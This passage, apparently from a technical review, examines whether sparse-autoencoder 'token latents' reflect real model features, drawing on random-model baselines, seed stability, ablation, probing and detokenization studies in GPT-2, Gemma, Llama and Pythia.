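Two earlier studies found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues reported that explanation scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Random models also scored lower at Pythia's smallest size, so scale may explain most of the disagreement. Dictionary width could contribute, because a fixed ratio of latents to dimensions gives larger models wider dictionaries. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so its dictionaries have 32,768 latents, or about two for every three vocabulary items. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions and gets about five latents per item. But when Heap and colleagues varied the width eightfold on Pythia-160M, the variants stayed in the same order, so width is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

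*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, the other study, used language models trained on records of chess and Othello games. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found many latents for surface properties, such as the presence of certain tokens, but also latents for the position on the board, such as a knight on f3. The models are given only a list of moves, so they have to work out the position from it. For each of hundreds of board properties, the team scored the latent that detected it best, then averaged the scores. According to Heap and colleagues' summary, dictionaries from the trained chess model extracted such structure considerably better than dictionaries from a random one.

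Heap's team attributes the contrast with language to sparsity. A concept in text often corresponds to a rare word, whereas a useful concept in chess may appear in many positions. The choice of test probably matters too. Any latent whose firing is predictable gets a high explanation score, and a token latent's firing is very predictable. Carrying the current token forward isn't enough to pass a test based on board positions, which requires information that the token doesn't contain.

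### Random parts in the dictionary

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but limited what the dictionary could learn. They froze either the encoder rows or the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows their results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

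| Dictionary | Explained variance | Classifying text with one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper concludes that the baselines match fully trained dictionaries on interpretability, classification and editing. That is a generous reading, because the best scores come from different baselines and no single baseline matches the trained dictionary on every measure. Every baseline also explained significantly less variance than the trained dictionary.

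Latents that count as "near random" under the milder restriction can also still learn to point substantially towards a feature. A latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The frozen encoder is a stricter test of what makes latents interpretable. Each latent's encoder row stays random, so training sets only the latent's activation threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction when active. About 30% of the latents still had explanations that were right more than 70% of the time, in a test where guessing would be right half the time. Some latents from the frozen dictionaries also sound quite abstract, including one for words about measurements and quantities. A good explanation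 is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found one of the model's features, for both semantic and token latents. Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure whether semantic or token latents become more common when part of the dictionary is random.

They also trained dictionaries on artificial data with 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency. Three of the four designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, top-k, recovered 43%. If common tokens behave like these frequent features, the result fits the earlier expectation that common tokens get latents before rare ones.

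### Training again from a new seed

Another control changes only the random seed, which sets the dictionary's starting weights. Latents that disappear when the seed changes are partly a product of chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B. An earlier post from EleutherAI, their research group, reported that about 53% were shared in another comparison and that many of the unshared latents were interpretable.

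Overlap usually falls as dictionaries get wider. In one series in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), it dropped from 91.8% with 512 latents to 54.5% with 32,768, although the wider dictionary also had twice as many active latents. A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well long before its individual latents stabilise. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of latents closely matched. That share rose to 29% after 50 million tokens.

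Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, using the same data in the same order. For each latent, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They called a latent stable if this share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. About half of the latents were stable and 8–10% were unstable.

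A language model then wrote explanations for the latents. The table shows how often certain words appeared in the explanations that passed a quality threshold.

| Word in the explanation | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

Unstable latents often responded to punctuation or word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable latents ranged from single words and close synonyms to concepts that many words can express. Token entropy didn't separate the two groups cleanly, because each contained both narrow and broad latents.

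Most latents whose explanations describe a surface pattern as a "substring" are stable, even though the word appears in a higher percentage of unstable explanations. The table covers 6,547 stable latents and 1,020 unstable ones, so "substring" appears in about 740 stable explanations and 400 unstable ones.

Unstable latents also contribute less to the reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of latents, removing unstable ones damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group.

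### Whether token latents are arbitrary

These results are evidence that not all token latents are accidents of training. Latents for whole words can reappear with nearly every seed, though many latents for fragments don't. Even the unstable latents have decoder directions that lie mostly in a limited part of the activation space, which is similar from one seed to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries find the same region but divide it differently. In an artificial example, they placed 20 features in a two-dimensional plane and another 80 in general directions. Latents for the 80 reappeared almost every time, but latents for features in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. If GPT-2 represents word fragments in a similarly crowded region, dictionaries trained from different seeds would consistently find spelling information there, but not the same individual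 latents for "Tor" or "Tro".

However, stability doesn't show that a latent matches a feature of the model, because all 96 dictionaries share the same objective, width and $k$. Merging the features of "short" saves slots with any seed, so a merged token latent could reappear every time. The matching rule is also too loose to detect absorption. In the earlier two-feature example, the token latent's decoder directions with and without absorption have a cosine similarity of 0.71, just enough to count as a match.

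The number of unstable latents also depends on how the dictionary is trained, so it is not a fixed property of the model. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents in GPT-2, but they reconstructed activations less well than top-k dictionaries of similar sparsity. In top-k dictionaries, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that another change to training makes decoder directions more similar across seeds.

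Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The latents could still have good explanations, but few were stable across seeds. This is slightly surprising, because a lookup table of token latents should be the same for every seed. The dictionary's width may explain the instability. With 16,384 latents for 50,257 vocabulary items, about three tokens have to share each latent, and random embeddings provide no natural groups. Dictionaries trained from different seeds may therefore group the tokens differently. A trained model gives related words similar vectors, so dictionaries can find the same groups from every seed.

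Width also affects how stability varies with depth. The table shows the share of unstable latents in the team's top-k dictionaries for trained models.

| Model | Layer | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% |

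In the narrower dictionaries, the earliest layer tested has by far the most unstable latents. In the wider ones, the difference shrinks in GPT-2 and almost disappears in Gemma, so some of the extra instability in early layers may come from having too few latents to cover the tokens and fragments. Pythia-160M doesn't fit the pattern of wider dictionaries reducing this difference, since 46.8% of the latents in its wide layer-7 dictionary were unstable. The detailed analysis of explanations covers only layer 7 of GPT-2, so it isn't clear whether the additional unstable latents at layer 4 respond to spelling.

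## Whether the model itself uses token identity in early layers

The model may not use token latents, even ones that reappear with nearly every seed. A transformer with random weights also carries the current token forward, so we need evidence that a trained model's computation depends on that token. Early activations could mostly describe the current token even if the early layers did little with it. Those layers could also process tokens with no clear depth at which the processing ends.

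### Removing token latents

Cho and colleagues tested the latents selected by their decoder-based detector by removing them from the model's activations one at a time. Wherever latent $i$ fires with strength $f_i$, they subtract its contribution from the residual stream,

$$x \leftarrow x - f_i d_i$$

and let the model finish its computation. They record how much the logit of the latent's target token changes, averaged over the positions where the latent fires in 4,096 sequences of web text. Each latent has five random controls from the same dictionary, with average activations within a factor of two of its own.

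The experiment covered all 208 layers available across seven combinations of model and dictionary. In 178 layers, removing token latents lowered the target token's logit significantly more than removing controls did, after correction for the number of tests.

This test is an indirect measure of whether the model uses the token. At a position that holds "short", the model is predicting the next word, which is rarely another "short". The test shows whether the model becomes less likely to repeat "short", but not whether it gets worse at predicting plausible next words such as "circuit" or "film".

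The early effects are also small. In the first quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers, the average change in the token's logit was −0.020 for Gemma Scope and −0.006 for BatchTopK. If the other logits stay the same, these changes lower the token's odds by 2% and 0.6%. In the last quarter, the average changes were −0.262 and −0.182, which lower the odds by 23% and 17%.

### Why the logit falls almost by construction

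GPT-2, like the Gemma models, scores predictions with its embedding matrix. Ignoring some learned scaling, the logit of token $t$ is $e_t \cdot x_{\text{final}} / \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the number by which the model's last normalisation step divides the vector. If later layers leave a latent's contribution alone, and $\sigma$ hardly changes, removing the latent changes the logit by

$$-\frac{f_i \, \|e_t\| \cos(d_i, e_t)}{\sigma}$$

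The detector accepts only latents whose cosine with the target token is above 0.2, so this direct effect is always negative. A random control's cosine is usually much closer to zero. Residual stream vectors tend to grow with depth, so latents in later layers can have larger $f_i$ relative to $\sigma$. The formula therefore also predicts much of the increase with depth.

The random controls have another weakness. The team measured them at positions where the token latent fires, but nearly all of a dictionary's latents are off at any one position. If the team removed only what each control contributed there, many of the removals changed almost nothing.

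*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) avoids this second problem by using controls that fire at the same position as the tested latent. Liu and Deng chose latents that promote a coherent group of tokens and removed each one on the text that activates it most. The logit of the latent's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. But they also chose these latents for their alignment with the output, so a large effect is unsurprising.

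Cho's team addressed alignment by looking for control latents whose cosine with the target token was within 0.02 of the token latent's. The median token latent had at most two such controls in the Gemma Scope dictionaries and none in the four Llama Scope layers they examined. When there were too few, they used the five latents with the closest cosines. The median gap in cosine was 0.18 in Gemma Scope and 0.51 in Llama Scope. The table shows the average change in the target token's logit.

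| Model and dictionaries | Layer | Token latents | Closest-aligned controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 1 | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| | 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| | 12 | −0.012 | +0.005 |
| | 18 | −0.140 | +0.007 |
| | 24 | −0.475 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 |
| | 8 | −0.510 | −0.221 |
| | 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 |
| | 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 |

The token latents had a significantly larger effect in all nine cases except layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B. But with gaps this wide, alignment could still explain part of the difference.

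A stricter comparison used only the 315 Gemma controls that were within 0.02. Their median change was almost exactly zero, compared with −0.0032 for the token latents, so the difference is tiny. This is better evidence that alignment isn't the whole explanation, but latents with low cosines are probably the easiest to match, so the 315 controls may still be less aligned as a group.

Llama-3.1-8B provides stronger evidence that the model uses early token information. Its scoring matrix is separate from its embedding matrix, so a latent that points along a token's embedding needn't affect that token's logit directly. Yet removing token latents from layer 1 lowered the logit by an average of 1.83 in the full experiment, enough to cut the token's odds by 84%. Unless the two matrices have learned similar directions, later layers must be converting the token information into a prediction.

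The controls at layer 1 also had a large effect, about two thirds as large as that of the token latents. Some of these controls may be token latents themselves, because the detector reached its 1% ceiling at this layer and the control group could include token latents that the detector had to leave out.

### Effects on later layers

Cho and colleagues test whether removing token latents disturbs later layers by using the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. In the Gemma models, removing early token latents caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as removing late ones. Cho and colleagues conclude that early token latents support the computation that follows, while late ones act directly on the output.

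Part of this difference arises because early layers have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, the first six layers are followed by an average of 22.5 layers, and the last six by an average of 2.5. The total appears to be a sum over later layers. If so, equal disruption per layer would give a ratio of nine. The result shows that the effects of early removals spread, but not that early token latents matter more to each later layer.

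### The same model with different dictionaries

The effect of removing a token latent also depends on the dictionary. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect on the logit was significant in 18 of 25 layers with the BatchTopK dictionaries but in 9 of 26 with Gemma Scope. The team also compared 627 pairs of latents in the two Gemma models that have both kinds of dictionary. Each pair had one latent from each kind, matched by token and layer. In layers 0 to 18, removing a BatchTopK latent moved its token down the model's ranking of next tokens by an average of 324 places, compared with 112 for Gemma Scope.

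A smaller experiment varied only the sparsity of top-k dictionaries for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, keeping the width at about 18,000. The number of token latents hardly changed.

| $k$ | Token latents | Average change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 169 | −0.152 |
| 50 | 176 | −0.094 |
| 75 | 180 | −0.060 |
| 100 | 179 | −0.036 |

The model is the same in every row, so its dependence on the tokens can't have changed. The rows differ in how much of the model's information about a token each dictionary puts into one latent. We would expect this trend if sparser dictionaries merge more of a token's features. However, the trend is weak across individual latents, with a rank correlation of 0.08. JumpReLU dictionaries didn't show it, and their average change stayed near −0.04 at L0 values of 14, 26 and 95.

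Cho and colleagues also describe Llama Scope's token latents as redundant. After they removed one, the token's rank on the same layer's logit lens no more than doubled in 96–98% of cases, compared with 62–71% for Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models. But this compares different models as well as different dictionaries. The logit lens may also be a poor test for Llama's early layers. If the scoring matrix can't decode a token from those layers, the token might start at rank 20,000, and removing the latent would count as damage only if it pushed the token's rank past 40,000.

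### Why a causal effect doesn't make a latent a unit

Suppose a token latent has a large effect even after careful controls. The model may still use several features that the latent has merged. In the earlier example, "short" is the sum of four features, $f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4$, and one token latent supplies all of them. If a later component reads the vector with a direction $w$, removing the latent changes the reading by

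$$-w \cdot (f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4) = -\sum_{j=1}^{4} w \cdot f_j$$

One component might use only a word's first letter and another only its part of speech. Removing the token latent would disturb both, even though neither depends on the whole word. Chanin and colleagues found, for example, that removing the latent for "short" affected Gemma's spelling only because the latent's decoder included the direction for words beginning with S.

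A component that does treat "short" as a unit would respond to the combination. For example, a neuron that computes

$$\text{ReLU}\big(x \cdot (f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4) - 3\big)$$

has an output of 1 when all four features are present and 0 when any one is missing. Removing a single feature therefore does as much damage as removing the token latent. Adding up the damage from four separate removals would give 4, compared with 1 for removing all the features together. For components that read the features separately and linearly, the two totals would be equal. Cho and colleagues removed only whole latents, so their results fit either explanation.

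### How much of the activation the current token explains

The sparsity argument depends on how much of an activation the current token determines. A direct measure is the share of the variance between tokens:

$$R^2_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu_t - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2}$$

Here $x$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $\mu_t$ is the average activation over all positions with token $t$, and $\mu$ is the average over all positions. For bare token embeddings, the share is 1. Measuring this share at every layer would show, without a sparse dictionary, how quickly the benefit of token latents should decline. The evidence so far, such as Dooms and Wilhelm's comparison of activations with those of isolated tokens, is less direct.

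Probes are the other main source of evidence. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token, the three before it and the one after it. On ordinary text in Llama-2-7b, accuracy for the current and previous tokens falls gradually with depth, while accuracy for the next token rises. This supports the usual view that token information fades in later layers.

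However, a probe can identify the token accurately even when the token explains little of the activation. Suppose each token contributes a vector of length 1 in a random direction, and the context contributes one of length 10, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The token accounts for only about 1% of the variance. But the context has a typical dot product of about 0.16 with any token's direction, so a probe can still pick the right token out of 32,000 about 98% of the time.

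In that case, the model could easily read the token, but a dictionary trained on squared error would gain little from a token latent. Conversely, a probe might fail on information that the model has re-encoded in a form the probe didn't learn. Probes are therefore a better measure of what is available to the model than of what a dictionary has to reconstruct.

### Joining word pieces

Before researchers counted token latents, they had found neurons in early layers that combine tokens into words, a process they call detokenization. According to Feucht and colleagues, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found early neurons that fire on the last token of multi-token words, famous names, compound words and LaTeX commands. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found neurons in Pythia models that respond to several unrelated token combinations,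 such as "apple developer" and the two pieces of "Bloomington". None of these neurons identifies a word by itself, so the model probably relies on several together.

At the last token of a multi-token word or name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the accuracy with which Feucht's probes identify the current and previous tokens drops sharply in the early layers. The first and middle tokens of names don't show such a sharp drop. When a name is a single token, the probes can still identify the token before it nearly 100% of the time, so the drop seems to be connected with joining tokens together. Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model replaces the tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

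They then used the size of this drop to search for sequences that the model treats as units, which worked less well. Of the roughly 1,800 sequences they found for Llama-2-7b in Wikipedia text, 45% were multi-token words or named entities. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% were. The method also missed almost all of the multi-token words and names in the text. The drop is therefore clear on average, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model treats a particular word as a unit.

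Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found evidence that Llama-2-7B recognises complete words. They made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words, keeping each piece in a position where it normally occurs. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the model's activation at the last piece. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last piece, where the word isn't yet complete, accuracy was 61%. This result reflects what the model has learned, since a transformer with random weights has no information about which sequences of pieces are words.

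The team also split words that normally have their own token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". By layer 15, the activation at the last piece was closer to the embedding of the original word than to any other token's embedding in more than 80% of cases. The activation at "ts" thus mostly identifies "cats". Word identity in the middle layers therefore differs from token identity, although the two coincide for single-token words.

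Kaplan and colleagues took words that normally have several tokens, inserted the activation from each word's last token into a new prompt, and asked the model to repeat the word. Activations from layers 5 to 7 worked for 64% of words. No layer's activation worked for about 23%, which may mean that the model doesn't store those words as units.

The model combines a word's tokens in two main steps. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a split word attends more to the tokens before it than a single-token word does, and in the following layers it attends less. Feed-forward layers then add information about the complete word. The team found this addition for 85% of words, and it occurred before the word could be read from the residual stream.

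More recent work confirms that this starts very early. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied GPT-2's first attention layer without running any text through it. The input to that layer is a token embedding $e$ plus a position vector, so part of each attention score depends only on the two tokens:

$$\frac{e_i W_h e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

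Here $W_h$ combines the query and key weights of attention head $h$, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ come from normalising the two vectors. In one head, "tarian" favours "Liber" most. In another, "iens" favours "sap" most, and "Jackson" favours "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Other parts of the score favour nearby positions, so the heads tend to attend to related tokens close by.

Any first layer has to work from tokens and positions because of the architecture, but GPT-2 has also learned which tokens belong together. This learned grouping is direct evidence that an early layer uses token identity, and it doesn't depend on a sparse dictionary or a probe.

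*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) extends the finding to twelve models. It reports that a few attention heads in Layer 1 send a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of a word, and that the same layer's MLP combines this signal with the last piece's own embedding. The same pattern holds for words of two to six pieces. After this stage, a single direction in the activations predicts well whether the model will form the word by its final layer. The paper describes the combination as a continuous transformation, which suggests something less rigid than looking up each word in a list.

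The early layers therefore do compute on tokens, but much of this computation turns them into representations of words and names. A dictionary trained on these layers should contain latents for individual tokens as well as for the words and names computed from them. The findings don't show what the proportions should be.

### Recognising tokens early and predicting them late

Liu and Deng use only weights, without any text, to separate two reasons why a latent in a sparse dictionary might be tied to particular tokens. They compare the latent's encoder row with the model's embedding matrix to see which input tokens should make it fire, and its decoder direction with the scoring matrix to see which output tokens it promotes.

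They call a latent "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. In this report's terms, such latents are closer to token latents than to semantic ones, although some are broader. One covers "freezer", "ice" and "cold", and another covers "your" in several languages.

Between 24% and 26% of latents in the Gemma 2 dictionaries pass the decoder threshold, compared with at most 1% in the counts by Cho and colleagues. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so the percentages don't measure how common token latents are. The change in the share with depth is more informative, and it stays similar when they move the thresholds, especially for decoders.

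In Gemma, the share is high in early layers, lower in the middle layers and high again near the output. The encoder and decoder tests give similar curves because Gemma embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, and because each latent's encoder and decoder point in similar directions.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, many early latents recognise particular input tokens, but hardly any do after the first third of the layers. The share of latents that promote particular output tokens starts near zero and passes 50% in the last layer. Much of the late-layer decline in Cho and colleagues' counts therefore reflects their choice of matrix, not a disappearance of latents tied to tokens.

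The encoder test similarly misses latents in deeper layers that detect a token from a representation unlike its embedding. Latents in early layers pass more easily because their input activations are still close to the embeddings.

Liu and Deng also estimated how strongly each latent's decoder direction affects attention in the next layer. In Gemma, latents tied to tokens generally have less influence on attention than other latents. In the early layers of Llama, latents that recognise input tokens can have more influence than others. The Llama result fits the evidence that early attention uses token identity to join word pieces. However, the dictionaries differ as well as the models, so Llama's separate matrices may not be the only reason for the difference.

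### No sharp boundary between stages

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that language models work in four stages, starting with detokenization. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy after most of these changes, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. They suggested treating that layer as an extension of the embedding. This description fits Pythia especially well because its attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token.

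Early layers in these models also give a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do. But Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as "fuzzy" and say that several stages can happen at once.

Cho and colleagues claim a sharper change between layers 0 and 1. They took the 50 directions along which each dictionary's decoders vary most and compared them with the next layer's, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same subspace).

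| Transition | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Layer 3 to 4 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Layer 4 to 5 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Average of later transitions | 0.92 | 0.51 |

Two random 50-dimensional subspaces would score about 0.22 in GPT-2's activation space and 0.13 in Gemma's. GPT-2's first transition is therefore barely above chance, and the jump to 0.95 is sharp. But only GPT-2's first transition starts from the raw embeddings. In Gemma-2-2B, both dictionaries are trained on activations taken after at least one block, and the score rises slowly and unevenly.

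The pattern is similar for individual latents. The share with no close match in the next layer falls from 87% to 16% after GPT-2's first transition, but only from 83% to 52% in Gemma. Token latents also persist through GPT-2's first transition better than other latents do, so the sharp change there isn't simply a loss of token information.

Studies that don't use dictionaries also find that the timing varies between models. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* places most detokenization in the first 6–30% of layers, depending on how the model encodes position and not on its size. In a 32-layer model, most detokenization would finish somewhere between layer 2 and layer 10. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gave models text one character at a time. Word representations formed early and then levelled off in Gemma-2-9B-It, but formed in two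 stages in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

The timing also varies within a model. Kaplan and colleagues could usually decode a whole word from its last token after three to five layers, but some words took up to 15. Feucht's probes became worse at identifying the current token in early layers when it ended a multi-token name, and much more gradually at other positions. The share of token latents in a layer averages over all these positions, so it can decline smoothly across layers even if the change at a particular word is abrupt.
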